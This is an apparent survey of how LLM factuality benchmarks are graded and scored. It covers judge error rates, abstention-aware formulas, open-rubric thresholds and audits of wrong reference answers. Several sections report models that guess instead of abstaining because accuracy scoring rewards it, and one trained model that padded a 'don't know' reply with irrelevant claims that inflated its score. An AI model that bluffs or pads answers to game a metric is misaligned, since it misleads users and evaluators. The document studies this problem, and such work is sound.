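Failing a whole response for one unsupported claim is much stricter than FActScore, especially for long responses. If every claim has a 99% chance of being supported and mistakes are unrelated, a response with 10 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 74% of the time. This favors responses that say less. The judges also fail responses that dodge the request, which catches empty ones, but if a user asked why a company's revenue fell, a response that gave only two of the four main reasons might still pass.

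The judges are often wrong when they fail a response. For the 320 human-rated responses that Cheng and colleagues used to choose them, the published precision and recall imply these results:

| | Passed | People agreed with a pass | People agreed with a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 89% | 40% |

People passed 79% of the responses, and the two judges passed 70% on average. If the leaderboard responses are similar, the published scores are too low, including the highest, 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

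### How wrong labels change an error rate

VeriScore has a similar weakness. Two researchers on Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from the original Llama model and 50 from each of the five trained versions. They saw the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts. If they couldn't tell whether the evidence supported a claim, it counted as unsupported, as it does in VeriScore. The two gave the same label to 203 claims. On those claims, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

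If *P* is the share of claims that VeriScore labels as supported, the corrected share of unsupported claims is

*E* = 0.03*P* + 0.65(1 − *P*)

For the original model, this gives:

| Task | Supported, by VeriScore | Unsupported, by VeriScore | Unsupported, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| General factual requests | 62% | 38% | 27% |

The correction removes about a third of the apparent errors. The corrected precision is 0.35 + 0.62*P*, so a 10-point gap between models shrinks to about 6 points. The order of the models stays the same if the labels are equally reliable for every model, but 50 claims per model are too few to check whether they are.

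These corrected figures are rough. The 203 claims exclude those on which the two people disagreed, which were probably the hardest, and human labels can be wrong, as they sometimes are in fact-checking datasets. The percentages also shouldn't be applied to a much more accurate model, because if nearly all its claims were true, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of its "unsupported" labels.

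Even the corrected rate measures whether claims are supported, not whether they are true, because the two people judged claims only by the evidence they were shown. A true claim would still count as unsupported if the search missed the evidence for it, so the result depends heavily on which evidence is used. When Amatya and colleagues replaced the search results with each person's Wikipedia article, the precision of most models fell by about 20 points for the same answers.

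Irrelevant claims raise the score. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one of the trained models said that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. VeriScore counts such claims as supported. Removing claims that a language model labelled irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because when the two people agreed with each other about an "irrelevant" label, they confirmed it only 55% of the time.

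### Testing whether scores fall as errors are added

Another way to check a method is to add errors to a correct answer and see whether the score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, in experiments first published in 2025, using 100 questions with paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions. A language model paraphrased each answer, ranked its facts by importance and then changed more of them in each of four steps, which gave 500 answers.

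One answer is about American Independence Day. The first step moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and the second changes the year to 1781. The third makes the holiday "an unofficial event". In the last step, the colonies escape Spanish instead of British rule.

The researchers then compared each method's scores with the level of corruption. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall correlation measures whether they put the answers in the right order. Since scores should fall as errors increase, −1 is perfect. These are some of the results:

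| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits, an entailment model checks | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B splits, an entailment model checks | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judges the whole answer | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Phi-4 14B judges the whole answer | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Prometheus 2 7B judges the whole answer | −0.62 | −0.70 |

RAGAS, a set of tools for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, splits both the answer and the reference answer into claims and compares them. Its average score fell from about 1 to 0.2 over the four steps, close to the share of facts that the last step leaves unchanged. The two rows for Llama 3.3 70B give the fairest comparison because they use the same model. It did better when it only had to split the answer into claims than when it had to judge the whole answer.

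However, the test favours claim-by-claim methods because it creates errors by changing separate facts, which is what those methods count. A judge of whole answers may be considering something else, such as whether the answer gets the main question right. In the Independence Day example, the question was which country the United States won its independence from. The answer still names Britain until the last step, so a judge could reasonably give it a high score until then.

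All the judges of whole answers were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the stronger judges available in 2026. The experiment supports splitting answers into claims. It doesn't test the search for evidence, where many of VeriScore's inconclusive verdicts come from, because every method already had the correct answer to compare against.

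## Turning grades into a score when a model may decline to answer

To rank models, a benchmark's builder has to combine the grades into a single score. If every response were either right or wrong, the builder could just count the right ones. Abstentions make scoring harder because a person who gets no answer can look elsewhere, whereas they might act on a wrong one. Formulas differ in how they score abstentions relative to wrong answers, so the choice of formula can change which of two models ranks higher.

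### Five scores from the same grades

Let *N* be the number of questions, *R* the number of right answers and *W* the number of wrong ones. These are the usual scores:

- Accuracy = *R* / *N*
- Accuracy on attempted questions = *R* / (*R* + *W*)
- F1 = 2*R* / (*N* + *R* + *W*)
- Net score = 100 (*R* − *W*) / *N*
- Hallucination rate = *W* / (*N* − *R*)

The F1 formula is a simplified form of the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. The net score is the main score of *AA-Omniscience*, where it is called the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. *AA-Omniscience* also has a grade for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. These answers count towards *N* but are counted as neither right nor wrong.

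Suppose two models each receive the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and declines 5. Model B gets 42 right and 18 wrong, and declines 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 42% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 52.6% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.513 | 0.525 |
| Net score | 5 | 24 |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 31% |

A leads on accuracy and B leads on everything else, though only narrowly on F1. A gives 8 more right answers than B and 27 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 8/27, or about 30%, of the benefit from a right one.

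### When guessing pays

When a model is scored on accuracy, giving an answer that has probability *q* of being right adds *q* to the expected number of right answers, while declining adds nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score unless the answer is certain to be wrong.

Under F1, one more attempt adds 1 to the denominator, whether the answer is right or wrong, and an expected 2*q* to the numerator. The expected score becomes

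(2*R* + 2*q*) / (*N* + *R* + *W* + 1)

Guessing raises the expected F1 when the model's confidence, *q*, is more than half the current F1. The same rule applies to F1@*K* in long answers.

If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, the expected gain from answering is *q* − *L*(1 − *q*). This is positive when *q* is above *L* / (1 + *L*). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the builder sets the penalty to

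*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The net score has a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%. Here are the thresholds for all five scores:

| Score | Answering improves it when confidence is above | For model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0% |
| F1 | Half the current F1 | 26% |
| Net score | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Its current value | 70% |
| Hallucination rate | Never | Never |

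If model B guessed at the 40 questions it declined, with a 30% chance of being right on each, it would get 12 more right and 28 more wrong on average. Its accuracy would rise from 42% to 54% and its F1 from 0.525 to 0.540, but its net score would fall from 24 to 8.

F1 rewards guessing most in the weakest models, because their scores are lowest. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o had an F1 of 38.4%, so a guess raised its expected score if the answer was more than 19% likely to be right. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F1 of 8.2%, the threshold was about 4%. Wei and colleagues recognised that F1 can reward guessing and suggested using a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero, because none got 90% of its attempted questions right.

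### o3 against GPT-5

The choice of score affects how models rank on FACTS Parametric, the part of the FACTS suite that tests memory. Cheng and colleagues rank models by accuracy but also publish F1, accuracy on attempted questions and the share of questions declined. The other figures below are calculated from theirs, assuming that every attempt that is not correct counts as wrong.

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
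|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Declined | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Wrong | 41.1% | 31.0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 58.2% | 64.3% |
| F1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Net score | 16 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 96% | 70% |

o3 ranks higher on accuracy, by less than the margin of error, and lower on every other score. Over 1,000 such questions it would give 13 more right answers than GPT-5 and 101 more wrong ones. Few users would want that trade. The search part has a similar case: Claude 4.5 Opus trails Grok 4 by 2.1 points on accuracy and leads it by 2.6 on F1.

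### What a hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A model that knows a lot has few of these, so a handful of mistakes can give it a high rate:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Model D | 20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |

D has the lower rate but gives wrong answers three times as often. The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If D correctly answered 20 of the questions it now declines, it would still give 30 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 30/80 (37.5%) to 30/60 (50%).

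To find how often a model is wrong across all questions, multiply its hallucination rate by the share it did not answer correctly:

*W* / *N* = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

This is how some models did when *AA-Omniscience* came out in November 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures in the first two:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
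|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about half the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a published net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

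A model that declined every question would therefore have come fourth. The paper acknowledges this weakness and adds that no real model came close to doing so. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest results from Artificial Analysis, which use the revised question set, with a net score of 67. That score and its accuracy of 79% imply that it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower hallucination rate at launch, even though it answered 31% of the questions it was given incorrectly.

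Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at its medium setting and Argon at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. They can be wrong on no more than about 4% of all questions, a third of the share that Claude Fable 5.2 gets wrong. But their net scores are at most 64, so they answer no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. They would suit someone who most needs to avoid mistakes, while Claude Fable 5.2 would suit someone who needs more answers and can check them. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines most questions, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

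### The argument that scoring causes hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy-based scoring is one reason models still invent facts. Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then after this stage the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

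Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But developers want high benchmark scores, and a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff on an exam because a blank answer gets no points.

One study of ten benchmarks used by popular leaderboards found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same incentive to guess in four widely used benchmarks. The incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a model with no knowledge still gains by guessing, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. In an open-answer test, a guess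 helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model has higher accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes. On FACTS Parametric, o4-mini is also more accurate than GPT-5 mini, 20.4% to 16.0%, but gives about four times as many wrong answers.

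The mathematics of this argument is sound, but the causal claim is harder to establish, because showing that guessing raises a score does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing that score. OpenAI says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that gives the confidence threshold and the penalty for a mistake. Suppose that a model has answers to five questions, with chances of 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 10% of being right. Its best choice depends on the threshold:

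| Threshold | Penalty | Questions worth answering | Expected points | Expected points if it answers all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All five | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 50% | 1 | The first three | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 3 | The first two | 1.0 | −3.6 |
| 90% | 9 | Only the first | 0.5 | −16.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the prompt. If it is hidden, a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another, and developers can reasonably disagree about which penalty is right. If the model is told the penalty, it can do well under all of them by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and declining to answer when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues also suggest adding these instructions to established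 benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many scores that reward guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric" question. They now prefer giving credit for abstaining to penalizing wrong answers, because they think the credit is easier to understand. A right answer scores 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*t* / (1 − *t*), which is the penalty version, so both rules lead to the same decisions. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

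Some benchmarks already give models partial guidance on when to answer. Epoch AI's instruction to treat SimpleQA Verified as a guessing game amounts to an open rubric with a threshold of zero. *AA-Omniscience* tells models that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

To show how a score can discourage improvement, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on SimpleQA. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained when the model judged its own two answers inconsistent. This reduced both mistakes and accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. Open rubrics favoured adopting it.

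Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal leaves some problems unsolved. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Three grades also don't capture the size of a mistake or the many ways of expressing partial doubt. Testing at several thresholds helps with the choice of penalty, because users can look at the result closest to their needs, but it doesn't address the limits of using three grades.

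### Whether penalties change the ranking

A penalty for wrong answers is of little use for comparing models if it doesn't change their ranking. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied six scoring schemes from education to 31 models on multiple-choice questions. One of them, negative marking, deducted 1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong answer to a question with *n* options, and it ranked the models much as plain accuracy did.

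This is weak evidence against larger penalties. With four options, the penalty is one-third of a point, which puts the threshold for answering at 25%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is right, so a model that can rule out one option should answer.

Another of the schemes is a tougher test. The model gives an answer and bets on it at one of three levels:

| Level | Right | Wrong | Best when confidence is |
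|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | Above 80% |

It also ranked the models in nearly the same order as accuracy did. This may be partly because all the models tended to state high confidence. They also rarely abstained on the easier question sets. Schemes in which a model gave a probability for each option, or could try again after a mistake, changed the order more.

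These results come from multiple-choice tests, where a model can often narrow down the options. Models differ more in how often they abstain on tests of obscure facts, where the choice of score does change how models rank, as it does for o3 and GPT-5.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Open rubrics also assume that a model can estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the threshold. There is some evidence that models can make this estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, predicted when the model would abstain, even without a stated threshold.

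The second part seems harder. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". On a subset of 500 questions, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

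Individual questions showed a similar problem. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, but without the extra line, some versions did so on up to 40% of questions.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain these failures. In another experiment, Moon showed the models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

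Larger models do better but still score poorly. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that always abstains. Abstaining more is therefore not enough to show that a model is following the rule. An evaluator also needs to check which questions the model declines and whether its choices change with the threshold.

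One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the result into a probability, and kept the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. With labels from the test questions, this worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. With labels from TriviaQA and a different set as the test, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at 75%, which suggests that a correction fitted to one set of questions may not suit another.

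Training might solve the problem more directly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt in which a model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. Other researchers had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk, but the paper attributes the result to a step in the training method.

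In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A common method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose that four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, which the method leaves unchanged. At 90%, they are 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so these also become 1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect on training in this case.

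He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Across eight benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

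This is good evidence that one model can learn to respond to different thresholds, although 81% is below the 90% requested. The model did best in mathematics. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy on attempted questions was on average 38 percentage points below the threshold, and its overall score was below zero. A version with 30 billion parameters did little better on this benchmark. The method has therefore made the least progress on obscure facts, where knowing when to decline would be most useful.

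## Finding wrong reference answers and measuring their effect

All these scoring formulas depend on correct reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, a model loses credit for giving the true answer and gains credit for repeating the benchmark's mistake. Haas and colleagues tried to remove such errors from SimpleQA when they made SimpleQA Verified. They also changed the topics and the difficulty, so it is easy to mistake the effect of those changes for the effect of the corrections.

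### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 | |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 | Topic mix |
| Drop questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 | Topic mix |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 | Topic mix |
| Respect web publishers' choices | 1,855 | 55.0 | Topic mix |
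| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 | Topic mix |
| Resolve conflicting sources, other answers | 1,117 | 56.1 | Reference answers |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 | Reference answers |
| Add acceptable ranges to numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 | Reference answers |
| Drop questions that leading models all get right | 1,000 | 55.6 | Difficulty |

The first three stages dealt with repetition. Haas and colleagues found questions with similar meanings by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. This identified the 119 questions on the founding of Colombian municipalities. They kept one about Tipacoque, for example, and dropped others about Motavita and Turbo. They also compared the questions' exact words and checked the matches by hand, which caught smaller groups, including eight questions on Indian vehicle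 registration codes and seven on episodes of *South Park*.

The fourth stage removed 809 questions, regardless of their quality, because their source websites had used controls to limit how AI developers use their content. The fifth reduced the share of answers that were dates or people's names, which together made up 57% of the original answers.

Haas and colleagues then checked the reference answers for conflicts, using several models with search tools and the original source pages. They corrected some answers and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had sources supporting different answers. They removed another 44 questions with numeric answers because the sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. Finally, they added the acceptable ranges.

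These three stages raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4. The ranges account for 1.9 of those points, and they mostly made the marking more lenient rather than correcting facts. Removing easy questions then cancelled most of the gain, so the final score is within a point of the original, although fewer than a quarter of the questions remain.

Only 145 of the 3,326 removed questions were dropped because of doubts about their answers. That is 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached this check. OpenAI had estimated a 3% error rate for the full set, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a question can have conflicting sources and still have the right reference answer. Haas and colleagues had also favoured hard questions since the first stage. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet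 had all answered incorrectly.

That preference also makes it hard to say why other models' scores changed. Compared with the original SimpleQA, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4. Better reference answers may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model also helped select the questions. Haas and colleagues published stage-by-stage scores only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the effects of better answers and question selection can't be separated for the other models.

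### How wrong answers change a score

Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* the share of faulty items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark. Then

Score = (1 − *e*) · *a* + *e* · *m*

If a fraction *e* of the reference answers is wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score 1 − *e*. With 3% wrong, it would score 97%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong reference answers.

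Wrong reference answers, like a grader's mistakes, matter most near this limit. Suppose a model never matches a wrong reference answer. If it gets 50% of the sound items right, only 6% of its apparent mistakes are due to faults in the benchmark. If it gets 99% right, 76% are, so a developer who studied its failures would mostly be studying items with wrong reference answers.

If *m* is the same for every model, wrong answers narrow the gaps between models but leave their order unchanged. To change the order, one model has to match the wrong answers more often than another:

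| | Accuracy on sound items | Matches on faulty items | Score if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Model Q | 78% | 30% | 73.2% |

Q ranks first even though it does worse on the sound items. This could happen if Q had been trained on the same mistaken web page that the question writer relied on. With these values of *m*, Q can overcome a deficit of up to 3.3 points on the sound items. If only 3% of the items were faulty, it could overcome 0.9 points. A low rate of faulty items is therefore mainly a problem when models have similar scores.

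### Why hard questions have more wrong answers

Adversarial filtering can turn a low error rate into a high one. Imagine 10,000 questions, of which 2% have a wrong reference answer. The models used as a filter fail 20% of the sound questions and all the faulty ones, and the builder keeps only the failures. Later, the builder filters the set again with newer models, which fail 20% of the sound questions that are left:

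| | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| After the first filter | 1,960 | 200 | 9.3% |
| After the second filter | 392 | 200 | 33.8% |

No new errors have appeared. In general, if *q* is the share of all questions that the builder keeps and *c* is the share of faulty questions that get through, the error rate after filtering is

*e*(kept) = *e* · *c* / *q*

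For the first filter, this is 0.02 × 1 / 0.216 = 0.093.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the same effect on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, and according to the main relabelling Guo used, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo found 1,892 images that 66 image classifiers all got wrong according to the original labels. Of those with a clear verdict from the main relabelling, 61% had a wrong original label. Under the other relabelling, the figure was 69%.

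These results imply that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images got through the filter, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Real models therefore don't fail every faulty item, unlike the models in the example above. One likely reason is that the classifiers had trained on ImageNet's own labels and learned some of the same mistakes. But the difference was still large enough that most of the images that got through had wrong labels.

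Checking the questions after filtering can prevent this. ImageNet-A is another set of images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones. In Guo's audit, an annotator who labelled a sample blind put ImageNet-A's error rate at 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. People also checked the FACTS Parametric questions after filtering. In the example, reviewing only the 2,160 questions left by the first filter would uncover all 200 faulty ones and take about a fifth of the effort of reviewing all 10,000.

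A high error rate doesn't always distort comparisons much. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in another filtered set, ImageNet-Hard, had no correct label. Scoring models against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved no model in the top ten by more than two places.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe their strict filtering process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors tested each question on leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for expert reviewers, who helped choose the final set. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes.

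A question with a wrong reference answer can easily pass such a filter, so catching the mistake depends largely on the reviewers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. It also reports that an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientists, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. HLE's organisers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty.

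In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts checked every item, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decisions. They approved 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One repaired item described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the original reference answer put the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem.

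These are some of the scores, in percent, on the questions without images:

| Model | All questions, before | After | Repaired questions only, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

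On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Over the full set, the ranking stayed the same, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7 points to 5. The original exam had therefore ranked the models correctly but understated every model's ability.

The 1,143 repairs cover 46% of the exam, but some of them changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. In the table, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on items whose question or answer was changed and 10 points overall, which implies that those items make up about a quarter of the set.

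### Random samples for estimating an error rate

If every item has the same chance of review, the share of faulty items in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole benchmark. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) audited random samples from 12 Icelandic tests. Three annotators labelled each sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The severely flawed category included both wrong answers and very poor translations.

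Many items in the machine-translated tests were not valid. None of the 250 items sampled from the Icelandic HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, was valid. In one machine translation of ARC, a set of science questions, 20% of items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In another version of ARC, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. The annotators found no severely flawed items among 109 from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted, though with a sample of that size, up to about 3% of the full test could still be severely flawed.

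Human involvement did not always prevent errors. Human translators are supposed to have produced the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, but in one question the correct answer, the country Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird.

These percentages measure item quality rather than how much the flawed items affect scores. Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge that a model may understand a clumsy translation and still answer correctly. The annotators also disagreed fairly often about how serious a flaw was, so the split between "flawed" and "severely flawed" items is less certain than the share of valid items.

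The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an error rate of 8%, a margin of two percentage points takes about 740 randomly chosen items. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that lets auditors watch the estimate as they work and stop once it is precise enough, but this requires more checks. In the paper's test on 30,908 ImageNet labels, of which 8.1% were wrong, the method took a median of about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to reach the same margin.

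Auditors can also review suspicious items more heavily, as long as they correct for this afterwards. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels that two rounds of model review had agreed on. They found two errors, or 2.2%. Both were in a group of 149 labels, from which the reviewers had drawn 25. The weighted estimate is

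(149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.0085

or 0.85%. The unweighted figure would have made the labels look more than twice as bad.

Even in a well-chosen sample, reviewers find only the faults they look for. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, reviewers checked 150 items chosen without looking at any model's responses, and 149 passed. But the reviewers assumed that the source facts were correct, so the result shows that the items follow the benchmark's design and is little evidence that the reference answers are true.

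### Targeted searches for repairing a benchmark

Random sampling is a slow way to repair a benchmark. If 3% of the items are faulty, a reviewer has to read about 33 on average to find one. Auditors who want to fix errors therefore review the items they expect to be faulty, usually those where models disagree with the reference answer.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, did this with 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example has a document, a statement and a label that says whether the document supports the statement. Four leading models gave their own verdicts and explained them. On 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the label. Three model judges then looked for gaps and bad logic in the explanations, and only examples that passed all three checks went to people. This left 344 examples, a fifth of the set:

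| Verdict of the human reviewers | Examples |
|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

Four out of five flagged examples had a real problem, so the search was efficient, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole set. The wrong and ambiguous examples it found make up 16% of the set, and nobody reviewed the 1,405 unflagged examples by hand. If 2% of those also had wrong labels, the share of wrong labels in the set would rise from 6.7% to 8.3%. Checking a random sample of the unflagged examples would have given an estimate of how many were mislabeled. Because some of them may also be wrong or ambiguous, Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% to the original benchmarks as a whole.

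Flags are not always this reliable. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 used a search tool to check 998 questions on which models had disagreed with the reference answer. It found that the models were right and the reference answer wrong in 238 cases, but that the reference answer was right in 653, so treating every flag as an error would have damaged far more questions than it fixed.

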